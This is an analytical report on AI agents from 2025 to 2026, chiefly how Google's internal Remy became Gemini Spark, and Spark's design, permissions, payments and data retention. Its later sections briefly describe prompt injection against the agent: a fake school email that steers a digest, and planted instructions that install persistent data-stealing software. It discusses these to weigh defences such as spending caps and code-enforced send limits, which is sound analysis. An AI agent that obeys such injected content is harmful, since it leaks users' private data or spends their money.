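The company's main effort was for businesses. Microsoft's *Powering Frontier Transformation with Copilot and agents* (2026), dated 9 March, introduced Copilot Cowork, which carries out long tasks across a worker's email, files and meetings. Microsoft had reason to hurry. Fortune (2026) noted that its shares had fallen more than 14% since Claude Cowork appeared, at a time when investors feared that agents would reduce the demand for ordinary office software. (Share prices fall for many reasons, and the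 article gives no way to separate this one from the rest.)

Microsoft depended on Anthropic for Copilot Cowork. It said it had brought in the technology behind Claude Cowork, which the product's name reflects. According to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork*, customers in its early-access programme could use the agent from 30 March, with some skills from Anthropic and some from Microsoft. They first had to allow Anthropic to process their data, according to Microsoft's notice for administrators, *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier*. The notice gave no date for a general release.

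Other parts of Copilot used OpenAI's models as well as Anthropic's. In Researcher, a tool for writing reports, one model could write a draft and a second could review it, which raised the tool's score on a test of research quality by 13.8%. Microsoft was also developing its own models, but the ones Nadella named on the April call (Microsoft, 2026) turn speech into text or generate images, so they couldn't plan and run an agent's task. Two days before that call, Microsoft and OpenAI had ended their exclusivity clause (Directions on Microsoft, 2026), so OpenAI could now sell all its services through Microsoft's cloud competitors.

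Microsoft itself contributed the data and the controls. Its software already held customers' documents, calendars and permissions, and Copilot followed the same access rules. From 1 May it also sold Agent 365, which lets IT departments monitor their agents, for $15 per user per month. Windows Report's *Microsoft Tests OpenClaw-Inspired Features to Make 365 Copilot Always-On AI Agent* relayed a report from April that the company wanted Copilot to watch inboxes and calendars continuously. Omar Shahine, a Microsoft vice president, confirmed that the company was exploring technologies like OpenClaw for businesses.

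### Was Google behind?

By release date, Google was early. Gemini Agent came out six days before the first version of OpenClaw and eight weeks before Claude Cowork.

| Agent | Available from | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Project Mariner | May 2025 (testers from December 2024) | US subscribers to Google AI Ultra, until 4 May 2026 |
| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | ChatGPT's paying customers |
| Gemini Agent | 18 November 2025 | US subscribers to Google AI Ultra |
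| OpenClaw | 24 November 2025 | Anyone able to install it and pay for a model |
| Claude Cowork | 12 January 2026 | Max subscribers at first, all paid Claude plans by April |
| Auto browse in Chrome | 28 January 2026 | US subscribers to Google AI Pro and Ultra |
| Copilot Tasks | 26 February 2026 | A small test group at launch, with a waitlist |
| Copilot Cowork | 30 March 2026 | Business customers in an early-access programme |
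| Codex with computer use | 16 April 2026 | ChatGPT users with a Mac, later in the EU and UK |
| ChatGPT workspace agents | 22 April 2026 | Business and education customers |

By mid-January, anyone could use Cowork for $20 a month. Google's Gemini Agent required the far more expensive Ultra plan, and its cheaper auto browse worked only in Chrome. Google also had not yet released a consumer agent comparable to OpenClaw and Cowork, which had both become known for working with the files on a person's own computer.

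Ability is much harder to judge, because nobody had tested these products side by side on the same errands. The closest comparison is a Browserbase test from October 2025, in which Google's model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's at using websites. It was out of date almost immediately, because Anthropic had already released a successor to the model tested, Claude Sonnet 4, in late September. By mid-April, Anthropic had also released three versions of its larger Opus model. The test covered only website use, so it doesn't show which agent is better at other tasks, such as sorting a folder of receipts.

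A round-the-clock personal agent has to keep working when the user's computer is off, have access to the user's accounts and files, and be open to ordinary people. OpenClaw met the first two conditions when run on a rented server. Cowork met the second and third. Workspace agents met the first two, but only for organisations. Copilot Tasks might have met all three if Microsoft had opened it to everyone. Gemini Agent could read a user's Gmail and run a task every morning, but it was unavailable to nearly everybody. Google's rivals were therefore ahead of it on several parts of such an agent, but none was yet selling a complete one to the general public.

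Counts of paying users don't reliably rank the personal agents either, because Google and Anthropic didn't publish figures for Gemini Agent or Cowork. Microsoft had the largest number, with over 20 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot at the end of April, up from 15 million a quarter earlier. But those seats cover everything in Copilot, including simple chat, and only some of those customers were in the early-access programme for Copilot Cowork. Directions on Microsoft said many customers paid 20 to 40% less than the list price of $30 a month. OpenAI's three million weekly Codex users were developers, and OpenClaw has no paid version.

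The best evidence that Google was behind comes from business customers. Ramp counts how many of the companies that use its cards and invoicing pay each AI provider. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that in April 2026, 34.4% of them paid Anthropic, up 3.8 percentage points in a month, and 32.3% paid OpenAI, down 2.9 points. This was the first time Anthropic had led. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had grown by only 0.3%, and that just over half of the businesses now paid for AI.

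These figures show two strong companies more than a single winner. The two shares add up to 66.7%, but only a little over 50% of businesses paid for any AI, so at least about 15% must have been paying both companies. Customers also switched easily. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* described Codex as doing the same tasks more cheaply than Anthropic's tools, with almost no cost to switch. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, listed reasons to doubt that Anthropic's lead would last, which according to VentureBeat included rising costs and a shortage of computing power.

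The index probably also understates Google and Microsoft. It is based on payments, so a company that gets Gemini or Copilot as part of a larger office contract may not appear as a separate AI customer. In its 19 May post, Ramp observed that Google and Microsoft had an indirect hold on their customers that Anthropic and OpenAI lacked. The index also covers spending on AI of every kind. A large part of Anthropic's business was in coding, so its rise is better evidence of demand from companies that employ programmers than from people who want help with everyday tasks.

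### What Google had that the others lacked

Google made its own leading models and also ran the services that many people use to manage their lives, including Gmail, Calendar, Drive, the Chrome browser and Android phones. Each rival had only some of this. Anthropic and OpenAI had the models, but their agents reached a user's email through connections to other companies' services, which could limit what the agents did. For example, Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 could search a mailbox but not send a message until July 2026, so before then Claude had to click through the website to send one. Microsoft had email, calendars and more than 1.6 billion Windows devices in use each month, but it needed Anthropic's technology for its most capable office agent. OpenClaw could connect to almost anything, but users had to set up the connections themselves.

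Cost may have mattered just as much. An agent that checks an inbox every few minutes uses a model all day, even when nothing interesting arrives. Bathgate argued that such a product makes sense only if each use of the model is cheap, and pointed to Google's own chips. Google had designed the newest of these to run models that were already trained. Microsoft also had its own chip, the Maia 200. Anthropic was short of computing power, so it would probably have struggled to supply a free or cheap agent to hundreds of millions of people.

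Google also gave away Gemma, a family of smaller models that people can run on their own computers. The latest improvement had made the largest version up to 2.5 times faster on an Apple M4, the chip in the small Macs that many users had bought to run OpenClaw. They could therefore run OpenClaw, which Google was supposedly trying to catch up with, on a Google model without paying Google.

Google already had these advantages before May 2026. It had owned the mailboxes and the browser for well over a decade, and since November it had had an agent that could use both, but it had offered that agent to only a small group of its customers.

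## The Remy report and whether Remy became Gemini Spark, May 2026

By early May 2026, Google employees were testing Remy, a more ambitious agent than Gemini Agent, in a staff-only version of the Gemini app. Testing a product on a company's own employees before release is known as dogfooding. Business Insider broke the news around 5 May after obtaining an internal Google document. UC Today's *Meet Remy* (2026) adds that two people familiar with the project also gave Business Insider information.

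According to the document, Remy would "take actions on your behalf" rather than only answer questions or write text. It would work across Google's services, monitor "things that matter to you", handle complex tasks without waiting to be asked, and learn the user's preferences over time.

eWeek, Bathgate and 9to5Google quoted the last few of these claims from an internal description, while UC Today attributed them to the two people. The internal description is the more likely source, because the first three outlets quoted the same sentence and it reads like advertising copy. In Bathgate's account, the two people mainly described what stage testing had reached and the plan to connect Remy to many Google services.

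Most of what the public learned about Remy therefore came from Google's pitch to its own employees. The pitch is good evidence of what Google wanted the agent to do, but it offers little evidence of how well the agent worked. None of these accounts describes a task that an employee gave Remy, such as rebooking a flight, or the result.

The report also gave no price or release date, and the description said that Gemini powered Remy but didn't name a version. eWeek noted that it was unclear how independently Remy could act and how it handled permissions, which are probably the most important details for an agent that might read someone's mail all day.

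Android Authority pointed out that the sources hadn't ruled out Remy being a tool only for Google's staff, though the words "work" and "school" made a public release seem more likely. "School" is the better clue, since few Google employees need help with schoolwork. The outlet still thought a launch at Google's developer conference on 19 and 20 May was probably too soon, and suggested that Google might only talk about its plans there.

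UC Today asked Google for comment, but neither its article nor the other trade accounts include a reply. Companies often refuse to discuss unreleased products, so Google's silence isn't evidence for or against the report.

### What other outlets added

Bathgate guessed that Remy would run on the user's own device with Gemma 4 by default and send harder jobs to a Gemini model in the cloud. The guess rested on OpenClaw's popularity as a local agent and on Gemma's recent speedup on Apple chips, which Bathgate called "a clear signal that something like Remy is in the works". The speedup was weak evidence, because a faster Gemma helps anyone who runs it on a Mac. The internal description of Remy also mentioned Gemini, a separate model family from Gemma. If Remy did become Spark, the guess was wrong, because Spark launched as a cloud agent running on Gemini 3.5.

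The comparison with OpenClaw also seems to have come from journalists, because the lines they quoted from the document don't mention OpenClaw or any other rival. Android Authority suggested that the name refers to *Ratatouille*, the film in which a rat called Remy cooks by hiding under a kitchen worker's hat and steering him by the hair.

A more serious confusion appeared in TechRadar's *Google is turning Gemini into a 24/7 AI agent*, which presented Remy and Gemini Agent as one product. It said Remy would be "Your 24/7 digital partner", could make purchases, and would have separate sections for scheduled tasks and for jobs waiting on the user. These details match text that 9to5Google had found in the Google app, where the product was called Gemini Agent. 9to5Google had published this text alongside the news about Remy but wrote only that the two "seem" to concern the same upgrade.

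Spark closely resembles the Remy in TechRadar's article, but part of that article describes the Google app, where Spark's name appeared several days later. So only the lines from Business Insider's document can serve as independent evidence about Remy when judging whether it became Spark.

### Pressure inside Google

Journalists had already reported worries at Google about falling behind, mainly in coding. Bloomberg Law's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (21 April 2026) described leaders as anxious because Anthropic and other rivals were offering businesses better and more popular coding tools. Unnamed current and former employees and executives said concern was growing at Google DeepMind in particular. Google was trying to unite some of its separate coding projects under one name.

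The Information reported that DeepMind had set up a "strike team" to improve its coding models. According to Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models*, DeepMind's researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Gemini. TechRadar's *‘We must urgently bridge the gap’* quotes a memo in which Google co-founder Sergey Brin told engineers and researchers to close "the gap in agentic execution" and turn the company's models into "primary developers" of code. Brin and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, were directly involved with the team.

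The strike team's priority was a model that could work on Google's own software, not an assistant to sort people's email. Google would have to train such a model on its private code, so it couldn't release the model to the public. The longer-term aim was to automate much of the work of AI researchers.

Even so, the work could have helped a consumer agent. Fixing a bug and planning a trip both require a model to carry out many steps, check the results and recover from mistakes. Spark also runs on the harness from Antigravity, Google's coding product, so improvements made for programmers could reach it fairly directly. But none of these reports links the strike team to Remy or Spark.

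The evidence of pressure over personal agents is much weaker. Google had moved some of Mariner's staff to higher-priority projects in March, but Android Authority didn't know whether Remy was one of those projects. UC Today wrote that Google had "arguably lagged" in consumer agents, but this was the outlet's opinion, not information from a Google employee. It also noted that Pichai had made agents central to Google's plans for making money from AI. This would have given the company a reason to build Remy even without OpenClaw.

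The dates also make it unlikely that Google started Spark in response to the alarm in April. Bloomberg's article appeared exactly four weeks before Google announced Spark, and a company would need longer than that to build an agent, connect it to Gmail and test it. Google may still have hurried to finish Spark.

### The names in the app's code

The next clues came from analysis of app code. Android apps come as package files, which outsiders can open and read. These files include the text that the app shows on screen, with an identifier for each piece. Companies often add the text for a new feature before they switch the feature on. 9to5Google warns that Google may never release the features it finds this way, and that its interpretation of the code may be wrong.

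On Monday 4 May, the day Google closed Mariner, version 17.20 of the Google app reached beta testers. It contained new text about "Gemini Agent", and 9to5Google thought this text described a major upgrade to the existing product. The agent would use skills and connected apps to contact people, share documents and buy things. It would learn about the user from their chats, tasks and uploaded files. The app would sort the agent's tasks by whether they were finished, in progress, scheduled or waiting for the user.

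The agent had a new name ten days later, on 14 May, when 9to5Google's *‘Gemini Spark’ is Google’s upcoming AI agent in the Gemini app* (2026) reported that version 17.23 called it "Gemini Spark". The name probably comes from the agent's icon, the spark from Gemini's logo drawn in motion like a comet. Some testers could already see Spark in a redesigned app with separate tabs for chat and the agent.

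Jetstream's *Gemini Agent Rebrands to "Gemini Spark"* (2026) printed some of the code, which is the clearest evidence of the change. One entry, `assistant_agent_quota_banner_body_ultra`, is a message that Gemini Agent will be available again when the user's limit resets. A new entry adds `_spark` to the end of the identifier and replaces "Gemini Agent" with "Gemini Spark" in the otherwise identical message. Both entries already had Japanese translations.

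Jetstream concluded that Google was partway through renaming the product, since both names were still in the code. Google might also have kept the old message for subscribers who would keep using the old agent for a while. In either case, Spark was taking Gemini Agent's place in the app. But a message about usage limits can't show whether the two ran on the same software, and Google could have put a completely new agent behind the same button.

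Also on 14 May, a user on X found a welcome screen for Spark in the web version of Gemini. TestingCatalog's *Google prepares Gemini Spark AI Agent ahead of I/O launch* (2026) reproduces the full text, which resembles the Gemini Agent text from ten days earlier. In both versions, Google promises help around the clock and lists the agent's sources of information as connected apps, chats, location and Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini draw on the user's other Google data.

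The 4 May text said that Gemini would save "browser and cookie data", whereas the new version referred to data from a remote browser and from "remote code execution". This suggests that the agent would browse and run programs on Google's computers, as Spark later did. The earlier text also warned that the agent might expose data unintentionally. The new one warned more specifically that it might share the user's information or make purchases without asking, even though Google had designed it to get permission first.

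Android Authority's *Gemini's Spark agent has leaked* (2026) reported more leaks the next day, describing screenshots from several people who had managed to switch Spark on. Users could create their own skills, and the agent could gather information from several Google apps for one task. The article added that Spark might use its own AI model, and that Google hadn't officially confirmed anything.

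The idea of a separate model may be connected to a post by the same X user on 3 May, before Business Insider's report, which said that Gemini contained a model called "Spark Robin". If that model belonged to the agent, Google was already using the name Spark while its staff were testing Remy. But the model's description, "Rich Visual Response", sounds more like a way of displaying answers than an agent, so this is weak evidence.

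The leaked text almost certainly belonged to the product Google later released. Two of the examples that 9to5Google found on 14 May, decluttering an inbox and compiling a custom news digest, appear in almost the same words in Google's help page *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*.

### Remy's description beside Spark's

Google announced Spark at its conference on 19 May. It planned to give the agent to trusted testers that week and to US Google AI Ultra subscribers the week after. Gizmodo presented Spark as Google's answer to OpenClaw, as other outlets had done with Remy. Google didn't mention Remy in the announcement, but much of its description of Spark was similar to the internal description of Remy.

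| What the internal description said about Remy | What Google wrote about Spark | How close they are |
|---|---|---|
| "24/7 personal agent" | "24/7 personal AI agent" | The same except for "AI" |
| For "work, school, and daily life" | Helps with "your digital life"; the examples include meeting notes and messages from a child's school | Similar uses, different words |
| "Powered by Gemini" | Runs on Gemini 3.5 | Consistent, but true of most Google AI products |
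| Makes the Gemini app "a true assistant" that acts for the user, "not just answer questions" | Turns Gemini from an assistant that answers questions into "an active partner" | The same contrast |
| "Deeply integrated across Google" | "Deeply integrated" with Gmail, Docs, Slides and similar tools | The same phrase, but a narrower claim |
| Monitors "things that matter to you" | Runs recurring tasks and triggers, such as checking card statements for new fees | Spark has a feature that would do this |
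| Handles "complex tasks proactively" | Manages tasks "proactively" and takes on "complex tasks" | Nearly the same |
| Learns "your preferences over time" | Not in the announcement, but the leaked welcome screen promised that Spark would understand users better with use | A match only with the leaked text |

The fourth row is the most striking because both texts present the agent as a change to the Gemini app itself and contrast answering questions with doing things for the user. The second text could easily be an edited version of the first.

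The other matches are weaker evidence than they seem, because many companies promise agents that work "24/7" or "on your behalf". Two separate teams at Google could have used the same phrases, perhaps with help from the same marketing department. The Gemini Agent text of 4 May also described a partner available "24/7".

Part of Remy's description also fits Daily Brief, another product Google announced on 19 May. Daily Brief looks through a user's email and calendar in the background and prepares a morning summary. It monitors things that matter to the user, who can steer it over time by rating its responses. But it doesn't carry out complex tasks, so it can't be all of Remy. Google may have divided Remy's planned features between Gemini Spark and Daily Brief.

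Spark's announcement also included details missing from the published parts of Remy's description. Google wrote that Spark would keep working after the user closed a laptop, would ask before spending money or sending email, and would later be able to use outside services such as OpenTable and Instacart. These additions aren't evidence against a link between Remy and Spark, because the internal description was only a few sentences long and Google had to reassure customers in ways it didn't have to reassure employees.

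### Was Remy the same agent as Spark?

Google doesn't appear to have confirmed a connection between Remy and Spark, so the answer depends on indirect evidence. Remy could have been Google's internal name for Spark, one of several projects that Google combined to make Spark, or a separate agent with a similar description.

The timing is the best reason to think Remy and Spark were the same agent. Google planned to give Spark to trusted testers in the week of 19 May, so its employees had almost certainly been using it for some time. Around 5 May, Business Insider reported that employees were testing Remy, which had nearly the same description, in the same app. If Remy wasn't Spark, Google's employees were probably testing two round-the-clock personal agents in the Gemini app at once. Business Insider's sources would also have described only the one that Google didn't release two weeks later.

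The different names are only weak evidence that Remy and Gemini Spark are separate agents. Companies use codenames so that a leak doesn't reveal the final name, and Google had already used two names for the agent in its app within ten days. None of the code that 9to5Google, Jetstream and TestingCatalog published contains "Remy", but a company would normally keep a name meant only for staff out of a public app.

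Some coverage suggests a looser connection. TestingCatalog wrote that Spark built on "the same direction" as Remy and Gemini Agent, without calling them one product. Android Authority's *Google’s upcoming 'Gemini Spark' could soon book your flights* (2026) describes Remy as an example of Google's earlier internal experiments and Spark as the next step. The article gives no source for this, and only a week earlier the same outlet had reported that employees were still testing Remy. It may have been summarising older news.

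Google combined several pieces of earlier work in Spark. Spark replaced Gemini Agent in the app and ran on Antigravity's harness, and Gemini Agent had used what Google learned from Mariner. Google was also merging some of its coding projects that spring, so it may plausibly have merged its agents too.

But Remy was probably the result of any such merger, not one of the parts. Its description covers an entire product, with a slogan and a list of intended uses, whereas a component such as a browser tool wouldn't need to help with "work, school, and daily life". Google also had little time to combine Remy with something else, because Spark's name appeared in the app only about nine days after Business Insider's report, and some testers could already open it. Google had most likely finished any merger before the report came out.

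The case for two separate agents is the weakest. Google does sometimes run overlapping projects, as it did with Mariner, Gemini Agent and auto browse. In October it also introduced a "universal Gemini agent". *Google just gave Gemini a new role to fill at work* (Sood, 2026) reported that this agent works across Google Workspace, Slack and Microsoft 365. But it is a poor match for Remy, because Google offered it only to enterprise customers, while Remy was also meant for school and daily life.

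In its announcement, Google named CC, a Google Labs project, as the experiment that led to Daily Brief, but it named no predecessor for Spark. This omission is only weak evidence that Spark had a different history from Remy, because Google had little reason to mention a codename it had never made public.

Remy was very probably the internal name for Spark. There is about a 75% chance that they were the same project, a 20% chance that Remy was one of several agents that Google merged into Spark, and a 5% chance that they were separate. These percentages are subjective estimates. The link between Spark and the upgraded Gemini Agent is much more certain, at well over 95%, because Google's own code supports it.

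If this is right, Business Insider described the product about two weeks before Google announced it. Some of the coverage treated Remy as an early experiment, and Android Authority doubted that it would launch so soon. Google was much closer to releasing a personal agent than outsiders thought, although it planned to offer the agent first to the small group of US Ultra subscribers who already had Gemini Agent.

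## How Gemini Spark works and what limits it

Gemini Spark, as Google announced it on 19 May 2026, combines a language model, a harness, computers in Google's data centres, and links to services run by Google and other companies. Google renamed it Tasks in October, according to *Gemini can now handle task requests for free, including calls to businesses* (Steele, 2026).

### Which model it ran on

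Google's announcement gave Spark's model as Gemini 3.5, which was a series of models. Google had released only one of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, said that Google was already using the more powerful Gemini 3.5 Pro internally and would release it the following month. The announcement therefore left unclear which of the two Spark used.

Gizmodo (2026) and Android Authority's *Google announces Gemini Spark to quietly run your digital life for you* both named Flash as the model Spark ran on. Google's FAQ answered the same question with "Gemini 3.5 Flash and Antigravity", which Willison (2026) called confusing. Antigravity isn't a model. On 20 May its website listed four products under that name: a desktop app, a command-line agent, a software development kit and the original code editor. Willison guessed that Spark might run on a program inside the development kit, but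 wasn't sure why Google would mention this to customers.

The answer most likely treated two separate components as one. Google wrote in the announcement that Spark "runs on Gemini 3.5 and uses the Antigravity harness".

Flash was a sensible choice for an agent that is always on. Pichai said it produced text four times as fast as other leading models, at less than half the price of comparable ones. The price matters more than the speed, because such an agent uses the model all day, and even a faster model has to wait for a slow website. By November, the free version of the agent used a newer model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026).

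### Antigravity and the cloud computers

Spark uses the harness from Antigravity, Google's platform for managing groups of AI agents. Antigravity began as a code editor for programmers who work with agents, and Google built it from a copy of Microsoft's VS Code. Google expanded the editor into the current platform in May 2026. The new desktop app, Antigravity 2.0, was meant for "all sorts of tasks", not only programming.

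Google's programmers were already using the platform heavily. Pichai said that Google's internal developer tools were processing half a trillion tokens a day in March and more than three trillion by the conference. This is reasonable evidence that the software could handle long coding jobs, but not that it could tell a school trip deadline from a fundraising appeal. Outsiders also can't examine the software as they can OpenClaw. Willison noted that the software kit contains a closed-source program, and that Google was replacing its open-source command-line agent with a closed-source Antigravity version for subscribers.

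Spark runs on what Pichai called "dedicated virtual machines" in Google Cloud. Willison found more detail in a Google post for business customers. Each task gets a new, temporary virtual machine, isolated from the others. Traffic passes through a gateway that enforces rules against data leaks. The user's credentials stay encrypted, so the agent never sees them. If someone tricks the agent into running a harmful program, the program should disappear with the machine.

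The consumer version keeps more data than this suggests. Google says on its help page that the remote browser saves cookies, including those that keep the user signed in to websites, and that the remote computer saves files and code for later sessions. Both descriptions can be true if Google stores this data separately and loads it into each new machine, but a harmful file could then return with the rest. Google warns of a similar danger, that a planted instruction could install compromised software that keeps extracting data. It suggests deleting the saved browser data and code files as a precaution.

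Hiding passwords from the agent is useful, but it protects only the passwords. If the browser is already signed in to a shop, the agent can place an order without a password.

### Links to Google's apps and to other services

Spark can do the most in Google's own apps. In Gmail it can search, summarise, label, forward and reply to messages. In Calendar it can find a time that suits several people and move or cancel meetings. It can create documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and rename or delete files in Drive. It can also draw on Maps, Flights, Hotels, YouTube and the user's contacts and photos.

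According to VentureBeat (2026), Spark works through direct connections to these apps instead of controlling a screen. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), updated on the day of the announcement, also describes a remote browser that Spark may use to complete tasks, so Spark had a slower way to reach other websites from the beginning. VentureBeat's claim that Spark could, at least initially, act only within systems Google had connected to it was therefore too strict.

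Google chose MCP to connect to other companies' services. On 19 May it announced connections to Instacart, the restaurant booking service OpenTable and the design tool Canva, with more than 30 partners planned. These first worked only in the ordinary Gemini app. Spark began to get them on 1 July, according to Google's *What's new for Gemini Spark* (2026). Two days earlier, Google had begun letting users connect Spark to any service that had its own MCP server, including services they had built themselves. By November, users could link more than 50 outside apps, according to Google's *Meet Tasks in Gemini*.

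### The school email digest

Google described its example, a daily digest of school deadlines, in one sentence, but its help page gives enough detail to reconstruct how the digest would work.

The parent might write, "Every weekday at 6:30, check my email for messages from the school, find anything with a deadline, and send a summary to me and Sam." This sets both the task and the schedule. The parent would benefit from saving the details as a skill, a plain text file that Gemini can help write. It could list the school's and football club's email addresses, the children's names and classes, and what counts as a deadline. Without a skill, the agent would have to decide each morning what was important, and it might include the cake sale on Monday but omit it on Tuesday.

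At 6:30 the schedule starts a run on Google's computers, even if the parent's phone is off. The agent searches Gmail for messages that have arrived since the last digest. It might find a newsletter asking for museum trip forms "by this Friday" and a later note from the teacher moving the deadline to Thursday. The agent has to work out the date of "this Friday" from the day the newsletter was sent, and recognise that the teacher's note changes the deadline. If the form is an attachment, the agent should open it too, because the fee may appear only there. It then writes one line: "Thursday 11 June: return the museum form and $12 (was Friday)."

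Google says it designed Spark to ask before it sends emails, which makes sending the digest awkward. If Spark asks every morning, the parent will have to approve about 180 digests in a typical American school year, and Sam will get nothing on days when the parent oversleeps. After the first few weeks, the parent will probably tap "approve" without reading. If one approval covers every later digest, nobody will check those digests before they go out.

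Google's help page is consistent with both arrangements. It lists sending messages among the actions Gemini is supposed to confirm with the user. But it says only that "some tasks" may require confirmation, and warns that a user who is offline may be unable to stop a scheduled run from doing something unintended. Switching to a shared document wouldn't avoid the problem, since users must also confirm Spark's edits to shared documents.

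The best solution would be a rule, enforced by ordinary code, that this schedule can send email only to the two parents. The rule would also limit the harm from prompt injection. A fake message from "the school office" might cause the agent to include something private in the digest, but the agent couldn't send that digest to a stranger. Google hasn't described such a rule for Spark.

Spark can also run only 15 tasks at a time. If 15 are already running at 6:30, the scheduled digest doesn't run. Few families are likely to reach that limit, but one that does couldn't tell a missed digest from a day without deadlines unless Spark reports the failure.

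Google demonstrated a similar job on stage, where, according to Gizmodo, Josh Woodward, the Google vice president in charge of the Gemini app, had Spark list the guests coming to a block party and write a document showing what each would bring. The document updated automatically when a new email about the party arrived. The demonstration covered the reading and writing steps of the school digest, but not the daily sending.

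### Permissions and purchases

Spark is optional, and users choose which apps it can use. According to Google's product page, app connections are off by default. Turning them on is much easier than setting up OpenClaw, but users have fairly coarse control over what they share. Google lists Workspace, which includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs, as a single connected app, so a parent who wants only the school digest apparently has to give Spark access to all of them.

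Google designed Spark to ask before it sends messages, changes the user's data, makes purchases, submits web forms or uses a Google account to sign in to a website. Some actions don't need confirmation. For instance, Spark can change or delete many entries in a private Google Tasks list at once. When a site requires a password or card number, Spark may hand the browser to the user. It also restricts its browsing to sites relevant to the task, so a search for a plumber shouldn't lead it to the user's bank.

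When reporters at the launch asked how Google would prevent unauthorised purchases, Woodward compared the approach to "giving a teenager their first debit card", with limits and constraints. The agent couldn't buy anything on its own at first, but Google was preparing a system that would allow it more freedom later.

The comparison works better for money than for information. A parent who puts $50 on a card can lose at most $50, but an agent with access to a mailbox can read 15 years of email, and nobody can get back a medical result that it sends to the wrong person.

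Google's system for purchases is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The user specifies a maximum price and which brands and products are acceptable. These conditions are recorded in a mandate, a digital record that the companies involved can check and that nobody should be able to change without detection. The agent can complete the purchase if an offer meets them. The protocol links the user, the shop and the payment company, and keeps a permanent record that they can consult if the user wants to return something.

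For example, a user might authorise the agent to spend up to $60 on one brand of dog food. The agent could buy a bag at $54, but not one at $63. If delivery adds $8 to the $54 bag, the agent could buy it only if the limit excludes delivery, which the user may not have considered.

Google introduced purchases through AP2 in November 2026. Newsroom America reported that users can set a hard spending cap, and that Google works with American Express, Mastercard and Visa to replace card numbers with digital tokens. Customers keep their card's usual purchase protection. Steele added that Gemini still needs a person's approval before it gives out payment details. AP2 allows automatic purchases, so Google is being more cautious than the protocol requires. Users can review the agent's purchases on a new page in Google Wallet. In *Google Wallet adds Agents for Gemini purchases, starting with US profiles*,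 Rao and AssembleDebug (2026) reported finding the page on the web before it reached Android phones.

A good record doesn't settle who should pay for a mistake. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) argues that AP2's records can show what information each party received, but don't help a customer whose agent buys something they didn't approve. For example, a user might ask for a refundable flight under $400, and the agent might book a non-refundable one for $380. If the word "refundable" was left out of the mandate, the record will show a purchase within the agreed limits, and the customer will have an unwanted ticket even though the airline did nothing wrong.

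AP2 also has competition from a protocol that the payment company Stripe and OpenAI released soon after it, according to Consumer Reports' *Takeaways from “The Race to Standardize Agentic Commerce” Webinar*. Stripe nevertheless sits on the technical council of another Google-backed standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol, which gives agents and shops a common language for the whole shopping process. The companies evidently expect to support more than one system for a while.

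### Why Google promised permission and warned of purchases without it

9to5Google quoted leaked text for new users that promised Spark would ask permission and warned, in the same sentence, that it might share information or buy things without asking. Google's privacy notice gives a milder warning that Gemini can make mistakes such as buying things or sharing data "unexpectedly".

The two statements are compatible because the first describes what Google intended and the second what can go wrong. Before Spark can ask about a sensitive action, something has to recognise the action as sensitive. This is easier when a button reads "Pay $40" than when it reads "Continue" and starts a free trial that becomes a paid subscription after a week. If the model makes that judgement, it will sometimes be wrong, and an attacker can use prompt injection to mislead it. Google's statement that Gemini is "designed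 to" ask doesn't show how much depends on the model and how much on code that the model can't override.

Even a very reliable agent would sometimes buy things without permission. Suppose Spark recognises 99.9% of purchases as purchases (an invented figure) and makes one a week for each user. The chance that a user has at least one unapproved purchase in a year is then about 5% (1 − 0.999^52). Most users would have none that year, but a million users would have about 52,000 in total. A company that expects that many has to print the warning, however good the confirmation step is. A spending cap is a valuable second defence if the payment system enforces it, because it would still work after the model had made a mistake.

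Sharing information differs from buying because Spark has to share some information to complete its tasks. It can't book a table without giving the restaurant a name, or order groceries without an address. Google tells users that Spark will share "necessary info" with third parties, which may include files, preferences and details they find sensitive. In browser tasks, Spark is supposed to show its plan first, and the user's approval may cover several websites at once. A user who approves a plan to compare insurance prices could therefore give five insurers their date of birth without realising it until later.

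As with Mariner, Google relies on the user's supervision, which it calls the most important protection. But users can't easily supervise an agent that Google advertises as working while their laptop is closed. On the other hand, as VentureBeat pointed out, an agent that asks for confirmation at every turn "isn't much of an agent at ...". For now, the safest tasks to leave running overnight are those that only read and report, since an error in a summary does much less harm than a mistaken payment.

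### What Spark reads and keeps

Spark draws on skills, past tasks and websites where the user is signed in, as well as connected apps, chats, location and Personal Intelligence. Google's product page says the agent "does not read your emails indiscriminately" and works under the user's direction. This describes how the agent uses its access, but it still needs permission to search the whole mailbox, even to find messages from one school.

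Google keeps several kinds of data, with different rules for each:

| Data | How long Google keeps it |
|---|---|
| Chats and other Gemini activity | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit, or delete it sooner |
| Chats that human reviewers have read | Up to three years, even if the user deletes the original |
| Remote browser data, such as sign-in cookies | For later sessions, until the user or Google deletes it or the user turns Spark off |
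| Files and code on the remote computer | For later sessions, until the user deletes them or turns Spark off |

Under the May privacy notice, Spark works only when a setting called Keep Activity is on. That setting saves the user's activity and lets Google use it to improve its services, including by training AI models. Human reviewers read a subset of chats after Google disconnects them from the user's account. Users who turn the setting off can still chat with ordinary Gemini but lose access to Spark. At launch, people therefore couldn't use Spark and also keep their future chats out of training.

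Google advises people not to enter confidential information they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. That advice is easier to follow with a chatbot, where the user types everything, than with Spark, which also draws on connected apps. In the school example, the parent types one sentence and Spark gets the rest from emails, including details about teachers and other people's children, who never chose to use Gemini. The remote computer may also save sensitive information from connected apps in its working files.

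Google says that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads, and promises to tell users if this changes. But if a user adds a product to Google's shopping cart from Gemini, or pays with Google Pay, Google saves the details in Wallet or Google Pay and may use them for ads, depending on the user's settings.

### Google's advantage and its cost to users

The Next Web's *Gemini Spark, a 24/7 agentic assistant you can email like a colleague* (2026) argued that Google's control of the operating system, browser, email service and cloud gave Spark an advantage over rival agents. Pichai argued more broadly that Google's own chips and models also help it improve its products faster. He said 13 Google products each had more than a billion users.

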